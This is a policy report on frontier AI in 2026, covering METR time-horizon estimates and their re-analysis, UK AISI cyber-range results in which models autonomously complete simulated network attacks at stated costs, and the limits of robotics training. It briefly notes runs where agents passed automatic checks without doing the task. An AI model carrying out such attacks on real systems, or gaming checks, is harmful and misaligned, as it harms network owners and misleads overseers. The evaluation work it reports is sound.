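# Frontier AI in coding, cyber offence and robotics in 2026: the evidence and what it means for policy

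## The three capabilities and who measures them

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their day. Most are large language models, which take in text and images and produce text. In 2026 the leading ones come mainly from the American companies Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. This report covers three abilities that concern governments. The models write and maintain software, attack simulated computer networks and, along with more specialised models, control robots and vehicles. Public test results are fairly plentiful for coding and hacking, but for information about robots, outsiders depend much more on the firms that build or operate them.

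### How an agent works

A language model on its own only produces text. An agent is an AI model that pursues a task over many steps by using tools such as a code editor, a browser or a terminal (the window in which programmers type commands). The scaffold is the software around the model that gives it those tools and runs its working loop. Many developers call this a "harness", and Anthropic treats the two words as synonyms. Usage is loose enough that the model-hosting company Hugging Face published a glossary, *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026).

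Suppose a clinic's booking website sends some patients reminder emails with the wrong date, and a programmer asks an agent to fix it. The scaffold sends the model the request and a list of available tools. The model has not yet received any of the website's code, so it first outputs a command to search for the part that writes the emails. The scaffold runs the command, adds the result to the running text and sends everything back to the model, which then outputs a command to open one of the files. A few rounds later, the model writes a small test that reproduces the error for a patient in another time zone. It edits the code and runs the tests. The new test passes but an old one now fails, so the model edits the code again. Once every test passes, the model writes a message to the programmer instead of a command, and the scaffold ends the loop. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026)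 describes how such a loop works in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent.

The same cycle used to repair a website can also carry out an attack on a test network with different tools, or control a robot with camera images as input and movement commands as output.

A sound test checks the state of the computer after the agent finishes, because the agent's closing message is weak evidence that it completed the task. Anthropic gives the example of an agent that reports a flight as booked. The test should check whether the reservation exists in the airline's database.

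### Who does the measuring

METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), a research non-profit, is best known for estimating the time horizons of AI agents. An agent's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert would take, at which METR predicts the agent will succeed at a stated rate. The AI Security Institute (AISI), part of the UK government, tests models for dangerous abilities, including hacking, often before release. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Department of Commerce, tests models for national-security risks and is the industry's main point of contact in the US government for such work. Epoch AI, a research organisation, collects benchmark results, runs its own tests and estimates trends in capability and cost. Developers also test their own models and publish results in system cards, which are long reports that accompany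 a release.

Developers choose what their system cards cover. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) tracks three categories of dangerous capability (biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement) but does not track robotics.

The outside evaluators are only partly independent, because they can't test an unreleased model unless its developer grants access. METR has piloted risk assessments with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon, and these companies have supplied it with model access and tokens. Developers therefore influence which models outsiders examine and when, though this is no reason to discard the results.

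### What a test result depends on

A score reflects the model, the scaffold and the token budget together. The token budget is the amount of text a model may read and write during one attempt, counted in tokens, which are fragments often shorter than a word. It serves as a measure of the computing used. A long task can take millions of tokens because an agent's record of commands and results grows with every step.

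Token budgets differ widely between tests. In *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, AISI caps its short hacking tasks at 2.5 million tokens per attempt to keep results comparable between models. It allows up to 100 million on its simulated networks, and found that performance would probably keep improving beyond that. The lower cap can hide some of a model's ability. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved five of the six longest tasks on every attempt under that cap, and all six on every attempt once it was removed.

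Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists a standard price of $8 per million tokens read and $40 per million written. At those rates, an attempt that uses 2.5 million tokens costs at most $100, and one that uses 100 million costs at most $4,000. A modestly funded attacker could afford even the larger sum, so results under a tight token cap are better for comparing models than for judging what an attacker could achieve.

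Elicitation means setting up a model so that a test shows its full ability. In METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the evaluators first try a new model on a small practice set, choose a scaffold that suits it and fix failures unrelated to skill. They then run the model on the main set six times per task, for about 1,000 runs in all. Afterwards they check whether the token budget was large enough and look for runs in which the agent passed the automatic check without doing the task. The process typically takes at least one to two weeks. Without careful elicitation, a low score may reflect a poor set-up rather than a weak model.

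### What counts as capability in each domain

In software, capability means turning a request into working code that the program's owners would accept. Tests measure part of this. METR uses self-contained tasks with clear instructions and success criteria that a computer can check. It compares agents with people who have no background on the task, such as a new hire or a freelancer. An experienced employee who already understands the program would often be faster. Code can also pass every test and still be sent back by a colleague, and METR has found that agents do substantially worse when it scores their work as a whole rather than by an automatic check alone.

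For cyber offence, the relevant ability is carrying an attack through a network. Finding one weak point is seldom enough, so an attacker has to link many steps, keep track of what each one yielded and recover from dead ends. Evaluators test this on a cyber range, a simulated computer network on which an agent can attempt a whole attack. One of AISI's ranges takes 32 steps. Models have progressed through such tests faster than the testers expected. *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* (Shanklin, 2026) reports that AISI had expected its hardest test to hold "for a lot longer". The ranges AISI described earlier in the year were small networks without defenders, and the agent started with some access to the network.

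Physical capability is the ability to move objects or vehicles, for example to sort parcels, fold clothes or drive a passenger across a city. Some machines that do this run on a robot foundation model, which turns camera images and instructions into movements. The most important thing is how reliably a machine works in places and with objects that were not in its training.

The same success rate means different things in the three domains because failures have very different consequences. An attacker who succeeds once in ten attempts may need no more than that, provided the nine failures go unnoticed. A coding agent with the same record would waste its users' time, though tests and reviewers catch many of its mistakes before they do harm. A car that completed only one trip in ten safely would be useless.

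### Why robots learn more slowly

Much recent progress in coding and hacking comes from reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task many times and the training process strengthens whatever led to success. This requires a quick and reliable way to check whether an attempt succeeded. In coding, a computer can run a program's tests in seconds. In hacking exercises, the designer hides a string of characters in the target system, and an agent that produces the string has almost certainly broken in. Tasks that a computer can check automatically are called verifiable tasks.

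Robotics has few of these advantages. A thousand copies of a coding agent can each make a ten-minute attempt in parallel and finish in ten minutes, but a single robot arm would need about a week of continuous work to make as many attempts, and somebody would have to put the objects back after each one. Judging the outcome is also harder, since no simple program can tell whether a shirt is neatly folded. Training data is scarcer too. Developers of language models could start with an enormous stock of public text and code, but nobody had recorded robot movements on a similar scale, so companies have had to collect this data by steering robots by hand or filming people at work.

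Simulators remove some of these obstacles, and scores in simulation can rise very quickly. Anthropic ran the simulated robotics benchmark RoboDojo Sim internally and reports a score of 64.9% for Claude Fable 5.2, up from 27.6% for Fable 5.1, which was released ten weeks earlier. Between the same two models, the score on the coding benchmark FrontierCode 2.0 rose from 32.4% to 49.1%. Robotics can therefore progress as fast as software where a computer can set up the task and check the result. Only trials on hardware can show how much of the gain would carry over to a real gripper handling a real shirt.

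### The models of 2026

Most of the evidence from 2026 concerns the models below.

| Release in 2026 | Model | Developer | Who can use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 February | Claude Opus 4.6 | Anthropic | General public |
| 7 April | Claude Mythos Preview | Anthropic | Selected organisations |
| 23 April | GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | General public |
| 28 May | Claude Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | General public |
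| 9 June | Claude Fable 5 / Claude Mythos 5 | Anthropic | General public / approved organisations |
| 1 September | Claude Fable 5.1 / Claude Mythos 5.1 | Anthropic | General public / approved organisations |
| 3 September | GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | General public |
| 5 November | GPT-6 Cyber | OpenAI | Approved security teams |
| 9 November | Claude Fable 5.2 / Claude Mythos 5.2 | Anthropic | General public / approved organisations |
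| 17 November | GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | General public |

Results go out of date quickly. OpenAI's president called GPT-6 Astra a "generational leap" when the company released it, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra less than eleven weeks later. Rojas (2026) reports in *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models* that the new model scored 5.2 points higher on a test of multi-step professional work, at under a third of the cost.

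The paired names in the table reflect a difference in safeguards, which are the refusal training, filters and monitoring that stop a released model from helping with harmful requests. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model, and that Fable carries strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that, when Fable 5 launched, the system passed requests it flagged as risky to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic set the filter cautiously and accepted that some legitimate security work would also go to the weaker model.

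A hacking score therefore needs a label showing whether the model's safeguards were on. Scores with safeguards on show roughly what an ordinary customer can get, while scores with them off show what the model can do for an approved user or anyone who gets round the filters. Anthropic reports its headline hacking results for Mythos 5.2, not Fable 5.2. On the CyScenarioBench benchmark, Mythos 5.2 scored 76.3% and GPT-6 Cyber 61%, but the companies' figures are based on different sets of tasks, so the gap is weak evidence of which model is better at hacking.

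Safeguards of this sort work only while the developer controls access. Anyone can download, run and modify the parameters of an open-weight model, which are the numbers set during training. Users can remove the model's refusal training and run it without filters or monitoring, and the developer cannot recall it. *Claude Fable 5.2 brings big gains in coding and robotics* (Gangwar, 2026) mentions in passing that Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 and Mythos 5 from all customers in June 2026 after a US government directive. A developer of open-weight models could not have complied in the same way, because other people would already have had copies.

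Developers also hold stronger models than any they have released. A single model name can cover several versions. AISI, for example, tested a later version of Mythos Preview and found it better at hacking than the one it had tested before. METR warns readers not to treat its published figures as a complete record of the most capable models. Public results are best treated as a lower bound on the capabilities of the leading companies' internal models.

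### Kinds of evidence

No single method covers all of this. AISI says its hacking results do not show how well the same abilities would work against defended, real-world systems, and METR says an eight-hour time horizon does not mean AI can automate every job. Answering questions about actual use requires evidence from that use, which is slower to gather and harder to compare across models.

| Kind of evidence | Question it can answer |
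|---|---|
| Timed tasks | How long a self-contained job, in human working time, can an agent finish alone? |
| Attack simulations | Can an agent carry an attack through a test network, and at what cost? |
| Experiments with people | How much better or faster do people work with AI than without it? |
| Records of real work | What do agents contribute to working software projects, and does it last? |
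| Real incidents | What have attackers and defenders already done with AI? |
| Robot trials | How often does a machine succeed, and in what surroundings? |
| Forecasts | When might an ability reach a given level if present trends continue or change? |

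## Timed tasks in software and hacking

Timed tasks measure an agent's ability by how long humans need for the tasks it can complete. METR introduced the method for software in 2025, and AISI uses a version of it for hacking. Both find that the length of the tasks agents can complete doubles every few months. Outside analysts who re-examined METR's data found that the growth rate holds up well, but that the estimates of task length in minutes or hours are far less certain.

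### How METR calculates a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) combines two existing sets of tasks, RE-Bench and HCAST, with 66 new shorter ones, all chosen so that the time a human would need could be estimated. Most of the tasks involve software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity. A short task may only require a fact that could be found with a web search, while a longer one may require building a classifier, a program that learns to sort items into categories.

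METR hires professionals with about five years of relevant experience on average and asks them to finish each task as fast as they can, generally with the same instructions and tools as the AI agent. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) describes how METR turns their timings into a task length. A task typically gets about four human attempts, and METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times. If the only two successes took two hours and eight hours, the task counts as four hours long. METR had no valid timing for 29% of the tasks, for instance because too few people succeeded, so it used an expert's estimate instead.

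The agent then attempts every task six times, and a program marks each attempt as a success or a failure. METR fits a logistic curve to the results. This is an S-shaped curve that gives a probability of success for a task of any length:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = β × log₂(H / t)

Here t is the time a human expert needs, p is the agent's probability of success and H is the agent's 50% horizon. The slope β sets how sharply the agent's chances fall each time the task doubles in length. When t equals H, the right-hand side is zero, so p is one half. METR estimates H and β separately for each model.

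Solving the formula for t gives the horizon at any other level of reliability. At 80%, p / (1 − p) equals 4, so:

80% horizon = H / 2^(ln 4 / β)

A hypothetical agent with a 50% horizon of 12 hours and a slope of 0.6 has an 80% horizon of about 2.4 hours. Dividing the natural logarithm of 4 (about 1.39) by the slope gives 2.31, the number of times the task length must halve for the predicted success rate to rise from 50% to 80%. That shortens the task by a factor of about five. The agent's predicted success rate is 65% on a six-hour task and 35% on a 24-hour one. With the same 50% horizon but a steeper slope of 0.9, its 80% horizon would be about 4.1 hours.

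At 99% reliability, the hypothetical agent's time horizon would be under four minutes. METR does not publish 99% horizons for real models. To estimate them, it would need many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could distort the result.

Even the 80% figure deserves some caution. The curve has only two adjustable numbers, so the 80% horizon is not a separate measurement. In a note on the method's limits, METR (2026) describes the 80% figure as something of an afterthought and explains that an agent can improve on the hardest tasks yet end up with a lower 80% horizon, because the extra successes flatten the whole fitted curve.

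To get a doubling time, METR plots the models' horizons on a logarithmic scale against their release dates and fits a straight line. METR calculates the horizons without using release dates, so the exponential growth comes from the data rather than the method.

### What the hours mean

The hours in a 12-hour horizon measure how long tasks take a human, not how long an agent can work without help. When agents complete a task, they are typically several times faster than people, largely because they take fewer actions. They often write a piece of code in one go and need to look up less.

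The hours also don't measure the total amount of work. METR would count a thousand one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could each solve one. A long task is one that people can't easily divide among themselves, such as debugging a complex system in which each repair exposes a new fault.

The 50% is also an average across tasks of similar length, not an agent's chance of success on each one. Agents often succeed consistently on some tasks and fail consistently on others. METR gives the example of GPT-5, which had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes on the original tasks. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian found the same pattern across METR's data, where 83% of the sets of repeated attempts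 were all successes or all failures, compared with the roughly 60% expected if attempts were independent.

Because of this, trying again helps mainly on tasks where an agent's results are mixed. If every attempt were instead a coin toss, six attempts would bring at least one success 98% of the time. A user who knows which kinds of task an agent handles well can get much better than even odds.

### METR's results

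The original suite, released in March 2025, showed horizons doubling about every seven months between 2019 and 2025. In January 2026, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* raised the number of tasks from 170 to 228 and the number lasting eight hours or more from 14 to 31. METR also dropped or rewrote tasks that were confusing, badly scored or easy to cheat on. On the new suite, horizons had doubled every 131 days (about 4.3 months) since 2023.

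| Suite | Models released since | Doubling time | Confidence interval | Implied growth in a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original (TH1.0) | 2019 | 196 days | 162–223 days | 3.6-fold |
| Original (TH1.0) | 2023 | 165 days | 129–211 days | 4.6-fold |
| Time Horizon 1.1 | 2023 | 131 days | 107–161 days | 6.9-fold |
| Original (TH1.0) | 2024 | 109 days | – | 10-fold |
| Time Horizon 1.1 | 2024 | 89 days | – | 17-fold |

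For models released since 2023, the new task suite cut the estimated doubling time by about a fifth, even though METR was measuring mostly the same models. Time-horizon estimates fell for older models (by 57% for one version of GPT-4) and rose for newer ones (by 55% for GPT-5), which made the trend steeper. METR thinks the added tasks probably have a slightly different spread of difficulty. It had no rigid rule for selecting them, so there is no particular reason to treat either suite as the right one.

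METR moved its tests to different software in the same update. This mattered less, though GPT-4o and OpenAI's o3 did slightly but measurably better in the old set-up. METR attributed the difference to its scaffold and prompts.

The time horizon estimates for individual models have wide uncertainty intervals, and the strongest models have the widest. All the figures below are from the 1.1 suite. The figure for Claude Opus 4.6 comes from *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* by Cotra (2026), who works at METR.

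| Model | Released | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (first version) | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6–6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 0.5–1.8 hours |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1.2–3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2–8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8–12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | 5.3–66 hours |

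The upper end of the interval for Opus 4.6 is more than 12 times the lower end. Cotra does not take the 12-hour estimate literally. Opus 4.6 solved, at least once, 14 of the suite's 19 software engineering tasks that would take a person more than eight hours. When an agent fails so rarely, the data hardly show where its success rate would drop to one half, so the estimate depends heavily on the fitted curve. The lengths of the longest tasks are also mostly guesses, since METR had timed people on only five of the 31 tasks that last eight hours or more.

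Small decisions by the analyst then start to matter. According to METR's note on modelling assumptions (2026), correcting one curve-fitting mistake lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20% and changed earlier models' horizons less. METR made that correction in March, after publishing the January figures, so the values above for GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 may be a little high.

By May the 1.1 suite had reached its limit. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. A higher figure shows only that a model's abilities exceed what the suite can reliably measure.

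METR's next set of tasks, TH2, followed in November, with results in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). TH2 includes tasks that would take people far longer than those in the old set. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report in The Information that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that the doubling time is now about 3.6 months.

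The increase from Opus 4.6 to GPT-6 Astra roughly fits that pace. If a work week is 40 hours, the horizon rose from about 12 hours to 40 in the seven months between releases, doubling about every four months. This is only weak support for the trend, because the earlier figure is uncertain and the tasks changed between the two measurements.

Part of the apparent steady acceleration in doubling times, from seven months to 4.3 and then 3.6, comes from differences in the tasks and the period METR used. On the 1.1 suite, METR had already reported a doubling time of 89 days, or 2.9 months, for models released since 2024. Growth has probably been faster since 2024 than before, but these figures aren't enough to tell whether it sped up again during 2026.

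### Tasks that need judgement

The November update also covered work that a computer cannot mark. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) summarises MIT Technology Review's reporting on the update. In one exercise, models designed new tests for AI systems, and METR's researchers judged none of the designs useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

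Models seem to be getting better at this kind of work. METR rated newer ones such as Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing tests, whereas models a year earlier were "clearly below the bar". This is hard to reconcile with the finding that no design was useful, and Newsroom America does not explain what the bar was. Faisal reports that no model cleared it on judgement-heavy work.

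These results are limited, but they concern a weakness that the main suite could not have revealed. METR scores the suite automatically, so its tasks must have answers that a computer can check. Reinforcement learning also depends on such answers, so the suite samples the work for which models have been trained most effectively. Choosing a research direction is harder to score and to train for, because nobody may know for months whether the choice was good. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish. If he is right, evaluators will keep producing precise growth rates for checkable work but much vaguer assessments of other work.

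### AISI's time horizons for hacking

AISI applies the same idea to self-contained hacking tasks, in which a model has to find and exploit a weakness in a target system. The tasks test skills such as reverse engineering (working out how a program functions without its original code). AISI timed experts on a little over a third of the tasks and used experts' estimates for the rest.

AISI's settings are stricter than METR's. Its headline horizon requires 80% reliability, and the agent gets a simple scaffold and at most 2.5 million tokens. Under these conditions, AISI put the horizon of Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, at 16 minutes.

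The same model had a 50% horizon of about two hours on METR's original suite. With the slope from the invented example, raising the required reliability from 50% to 80% would by itself cut that to about 24 minutes. The token cap and the difference in tasks could easily account for the rest of the gap between the two horizons, so the gap does not show that the model was far worse at hacking than at programming.

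In November 2025, AISI estimated that cyber horizons were doubling every eight months, at both 50% and 80% reliability. In February 2026, it estimated that the 80% horizon had been doubling every 4.7 months since late 2024, when the first reasoning models appeared. These models are trained to write out intermediate steps before they answer. To check whether a single model was responsible for the result, AISI left out each model in turn and got doubling times between 4.1 and 5.0 months.

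Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then performed well above both trends. AISI considered it unclear whether this was an isolated jump or the start of a faster trend. Its tasks could not settle the question because only six take an expert eight hours or more, and the longest takes 12. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt despite the token cap, and GPT-5.5 nearly matched it. The results therefore give a lower bound on the two models' time horizons but little indication of how much higher the true values might be.

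Without the cap, success rates would be so high that AISI could not calculate a horizon. But with the cap, a model that does the same job with fewer tokens gets a longer horizon, so some of the measured progress may reflect greater efficiency rather than new skill. Greater efficiency is also a problem for defenders, because it makes attacks cheaper.

Attackers can often tolerate failure, so the 80% threshold understates what the models could do for them. At 50% reliability, the same models would complete much longer tasks, about five times longer with the invented slope. This advantage is limited because agents are consistent, and a given model will fail some tasks however often the attacker retries them.

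Using METR's data on software tasks, AISI calculated that 80% horizons had doubled every 4.2 months since late 2024, or every four months with Mythos Preview included. That is reassuringly close to AISI's own estimate of 4.7 months, but the two estimates are not fully independent because METR's suite contains cybersecurity tasks and both organisations follow the same small group of leading models.

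### How well the figures survive re-analysis

METR's formula assumes that each doubling of the time a task takes a human adds the same amount of difficulty, so going from three minutes to six counts as much as going from three hours to six. Nguyen and Fithian, statisticians at the University of California, Berkeley, tested this assumption on METR's data for 228 tasks and 26 models.

In their first alternative, Nguyen and Fithian replaced the logarithm of human time with a spline, a flexible curve made of smoothly joined pieces, and fitted its shape to the data. Their second used item-response theory, the statistics behind many standardised exams. It uses the pattern of right and wrong answers to estimate both how hard each question is and how able each candidate is. They treated tasks as the questions and AI models as the candidates. Each task had its own difficulty, which human time predicts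 only in part, and related tasks could share a tendency to be unusually hard or easy.

They found that difficulty hardly rises between about two and 30 minutes of human time, but rises roughly as METR assumes outside that range. A model can therefore go from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one with a fairly modest gain in ability, while the next tenfold increase, to five hours, takes a much larger one. The two steps look the same size on METR's chart.

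A flexible curve can always fit old data more closely, so Nguyen and Fithian also tested its predictions. They divided the 79 families of related tasks into five groups, fitted the curves on four groups and predicted the results on the fifth. Both alternatives beat the standard approach on all 12 measures of accuracy. Much of the improvement came from models with horizons between two and 15 minutes, most of which belong to GPT-4's generation. The old and new curves are nearly the same for the strongest models, so the correction changes estimates for 2023 and 2024 more than estimates for current models.

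When Nguyen and Fithian rescaled the estimates of the models' underlying ability from their re-analysis, they matched METR's published horizons almost exactly. METR's chart may therefore be a good record of growing ability even where its labels in minutes are wrong.

Nguyen and Fithian also warn that, beyond about a day, difficulty may not keep rising in the same way with the time a task takes humans. It could level off again for a stretch, or rise steeply. METR published results on much longer tasks the following month. A horizon of a work week is beyond the range Nguyen and Fithian examined, and an increase from one week to two may be easier or harder than earlier increases.

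Another weakness is that METR treats its human completion times as exact. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, carried the uncertainty in those times through to the final results. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation, but the horizons changed far more. If METR's human times were all too long or too short by as much as individual people typically differ, the horizons would shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Accounting for failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28–47%.

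The doubling time is so stable because an error that changes all task times by the same factor cancels out. Suppose one model has a horizon of one hour, a later model has a horizon of 12 hours, and all the human times should have been 2.3 times longer. The corrected horizons are 2.3 hours and about 28 hours. The later horizon is still 12 times the earlier one, so the number of doublings between them is the same.

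An error that grows with task length would not cancel out. ErnestScribbler gives the example that METR might have assigned its stronger people to its harder tasks, which nobody can check from the public data. If it did, the long tasks would look shorter than they should, and horizons would be growing faster than METR reports.

Moss (2026), in *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, fitted four plausible curves for the growth of time horizons to METR's 1.1 data and found that they fit past growth about equally well but gave sharply different forecasts. Moss also argues that METR's 80% horizons are wrong by a factor of about ten. This dispute matters most to anyone using an 80% horizon to decide which jobs an agent can do unsupervised.

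### Clean tasks and messy work

The most common objection to time horizons is that the tasks are much cleaner than real work, where instructions are often incomplete and requirements change halfway through. METR accepts most of this. Kwa and colleagues scored their tasks on 16 "messiness" factors, features that are common in real work and likely to trouble an agent, and found that agents did worse on the messier tasks.

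METR replies that when it estimated horizons in other fields, it found similar exponential growth starting from very different levels. Kwa and colleagues also found an exponential trend on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software repairs, but with a shorter doubling time, which they attributed to the method used to estimate human times. METR expects horizons to vary by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable tasks, and it does not claim that a 12-hour horizon in software carries over to accounting or law.

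A critic quoted by Transformer, an AI news publication, argues that the other benchmarks' agreement with METR's proves little because they share the same faults: many of the times they give for humans to complete tasks are guesses, their tasks are just as unrealistic, and AI developers train heavily for all of them.

*How to game the METR plot*, by the pseudonymous shash42 (2025), made a related point about the original suite. Only 14 tasks fell in the range of lengths that then decided a leading model's horizon, and most of those were hacking exercises or machine-learning problems, which developers were openly trying to improve on. One or two more successes could lift a horizon noticeably. The newer suites have more long tasks, so a few chance successes are less likely to distort the result, but they do not correct for developers training models in these two fields. Such training gives models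 real skill at hacking and machine learning, but it is doubtful whether that skill extends to work that developers cannot train for so easily.

The method may not work at all in some fields, because a horizon makes sense only if tasks that take people longer are also harder for AI. Nguyen and Fithian cite two cases in which the time people needed was a poor guide to whether an AI model would succeed: METR's own attempt with questions about videos, and a study by Mertens and colleagues of a broad range of tasks from the labour market.

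For these reasons, nobody can convert a horizon into a share of jobs. Most jobs also involve dealing with other people and pursuing goals that no program can score. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, points out that horizons measured on real work inside OpenAI and Google are far shorter than extrapolations of METR's chart suggest.

The objection is weaker for hacking, because whether an intruder has got into a system is usually a matter of fact, in real life as in tests. AISI's timed tasks are unrealistic mainly because each is self-contained, whereas an attacker inside a company's network has to use each success to achieve the next.

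## Simulated attacks on company networks

AISI uses simulated networks, called cyber ranges, to test whether models can carry out whole attacks. In April 2026 it reported that one model had solved its first company range in three out of ten attempts. By December, two OpenAI models had solved a much harder range in every attempt they finished. These results are good evidence of what an agent can do inside a network where nobody responds to it, but weak evidence of what it can do when a security team is active.

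### How a range differs from a capture-the-flag task

In a capture-the-flag task, an agent attacks one target until it finds a hidden string. A cyber range contains many machines, usually split into separate subnets so that access to one part does not give access to the rest. The agent receives a goal, such as taking over the whole network, and has to work out the order of the steps. It may learn something on one machine that only becomes useful hours later on another.

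*CyScenarioBench*, by Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, introduces a benchmark of attack scenarios. It reports that models that do well on individual tasks commonly fail when they have to put the tasks in sequence or repair their own errors. Irregular concludes that single-task tests underestimate the risk. They could just as well overestimate it, since high scores on separate tasks can hide a model's inability to combine them.

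AISI's capture-the-flag tasks were also becoming too easy. No model could complete the expert-level tasks before April 2025. A year later, Claude Mythos Preview completed them 73% of the time, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*.

### Seven models on two ranges

The Last Ones, AISI's 32-step range, simulates a small company's network with about 20 machines on four subnets. AISI now estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete the attack, up from 14 in its original study. The second range, Cooling Tower, has seven steps and simulates an attack on an industrial control system (the computers that run physical equipment). Both ranges contain a route that the designers left for an attacker to find, so AISI can score a failed attempt by how many steps of the route the agent completed.

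The original study, *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, compared seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. With a budget of 10 million tokens, the average number of steps completed on The Last Ones rose from 1.7 for GPT-4o, the oldest model, to 9.8 for Claude Opus 4.6, the newest. The best single run completed 22 steps, more than two-thirds of the total, but AISI equated this to only about six of the 14 hours of human work. The remaining steps take people longer on average, so the step count overstates how close the models came to a full attack.

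Progress on Cooling Tower was much slower. The most recent models completed an average of 1.2 to 1.4 of the seven steps, and no run got past the third.

Raising the token budget from 10 million to 100 million increased the number of completed steps by up to 59%. Opus 4.6 went from 9.8 steps to about 16. The operator can get this improvement by spending more money, without any extra skill. AISI found that performance rose log-linearly, meaning each tenfold increase in tokens adds roughly the same number of steps, and saw no sign of levelling off.

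A log-linear relationship also means that each further step costs more than the last. If Opus 4.6 kept gaining about six steps from each tenfold increase in budget, it would need several hundred times the larger budget to complete the remaining 16, and an attempt would cost tens of thousands of dollars. Mythos Preview, a better model that arrived two months later, completed the range far more cheaply, within 100 million tokens.

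An attempt of that size cost roughly $85 with either Opus 4.5 or Opus 4.6, according to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. This is far below the $4,000 ceiling implied by the list prices of Claude Fable 5.2, probably because an agent rereads its growing record at every step, and developers usually charge much less for text a model has recently processed than for new text.

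Recent models benefit most from large token budgets, so the cap also affects how fast the frontier appears to advance, as AISI later found. A comparison at 10 million tokens, like the one between GPT-4o and Opus 4.6, probably understates the newer model's lead.

### The first complete attacks

Mythos Preview was the first model to complete an attack on The Last Ones, succeeding in three of ten attempts. It averaged 22 steps across all ten, so the seven failed attempts must have averaged about 18. It did not complete Cooling Tower, but it got stuck in that range's ordinary office systems, so the failure is little evidence about how well it would attack industrial equipment.

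AISI then received a newer version of the same model, which solved The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and Cooling Tower in three of ten. GPT-5.5, released 16 days after Mythos Preview, solved The Last Ones in three of ten. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports AISI's view that the recent gains were not limited to one family of models.

Ten attempts are too few to rank these models. Three successes are consistent with a true success rate of about 7% to 65%, and six with a rate of about 26% to 88%. The change from no complete attacks to several is more informative than the difference between three and six.

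With a 30% success rate, an attacker who can retry unnoticed needs between three and four attempts on average to succeed. At the price of an Opus run, those attempts would cost just under $300. If the stronger model cost ten times as much to run, they would still cost less than $3,000.

By July, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had the best result on The Last Ones, ahead of Claude Mythos 5, according to The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance*. AISI had warned in April that ranges without defences would soon be so easy that they could not distinguish between the strongest models.

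### Zero Energy

AISI responded by building Zero Energy, a simulated network of an invented company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI spent five months designing, building and securing it. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the security firm SpecterOps helped build it and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. The builders analysed likely threats in advance and followed many standard defensive practices. Most importantly, they did not plant an attack route for the models to find.

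AISI published the results on 1 December in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). It tested three OpenAI models.

| Model | Completed runs that solved the range | Median time per solve | Median cost per solve |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

A twelfth run by GPT-6 Astra ended early because of an unrelated infrastructure fault. The fastest run by GPT-6.2 Astra took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost an estimated $50. News reports led with those figures, but a typical run took about three times as long and cost about three times as much. Both models cost roughly $10 an hour to run, far less than a security professional would charge.

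Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explains that the five months of human work on the range were spent building the network, not trying to break into it. Some coverage had mistakenly contrasted those months with the model's five hours. AISI says Zero Energy is significantly harder than The Last Ones but that it cannot quantify the difference.

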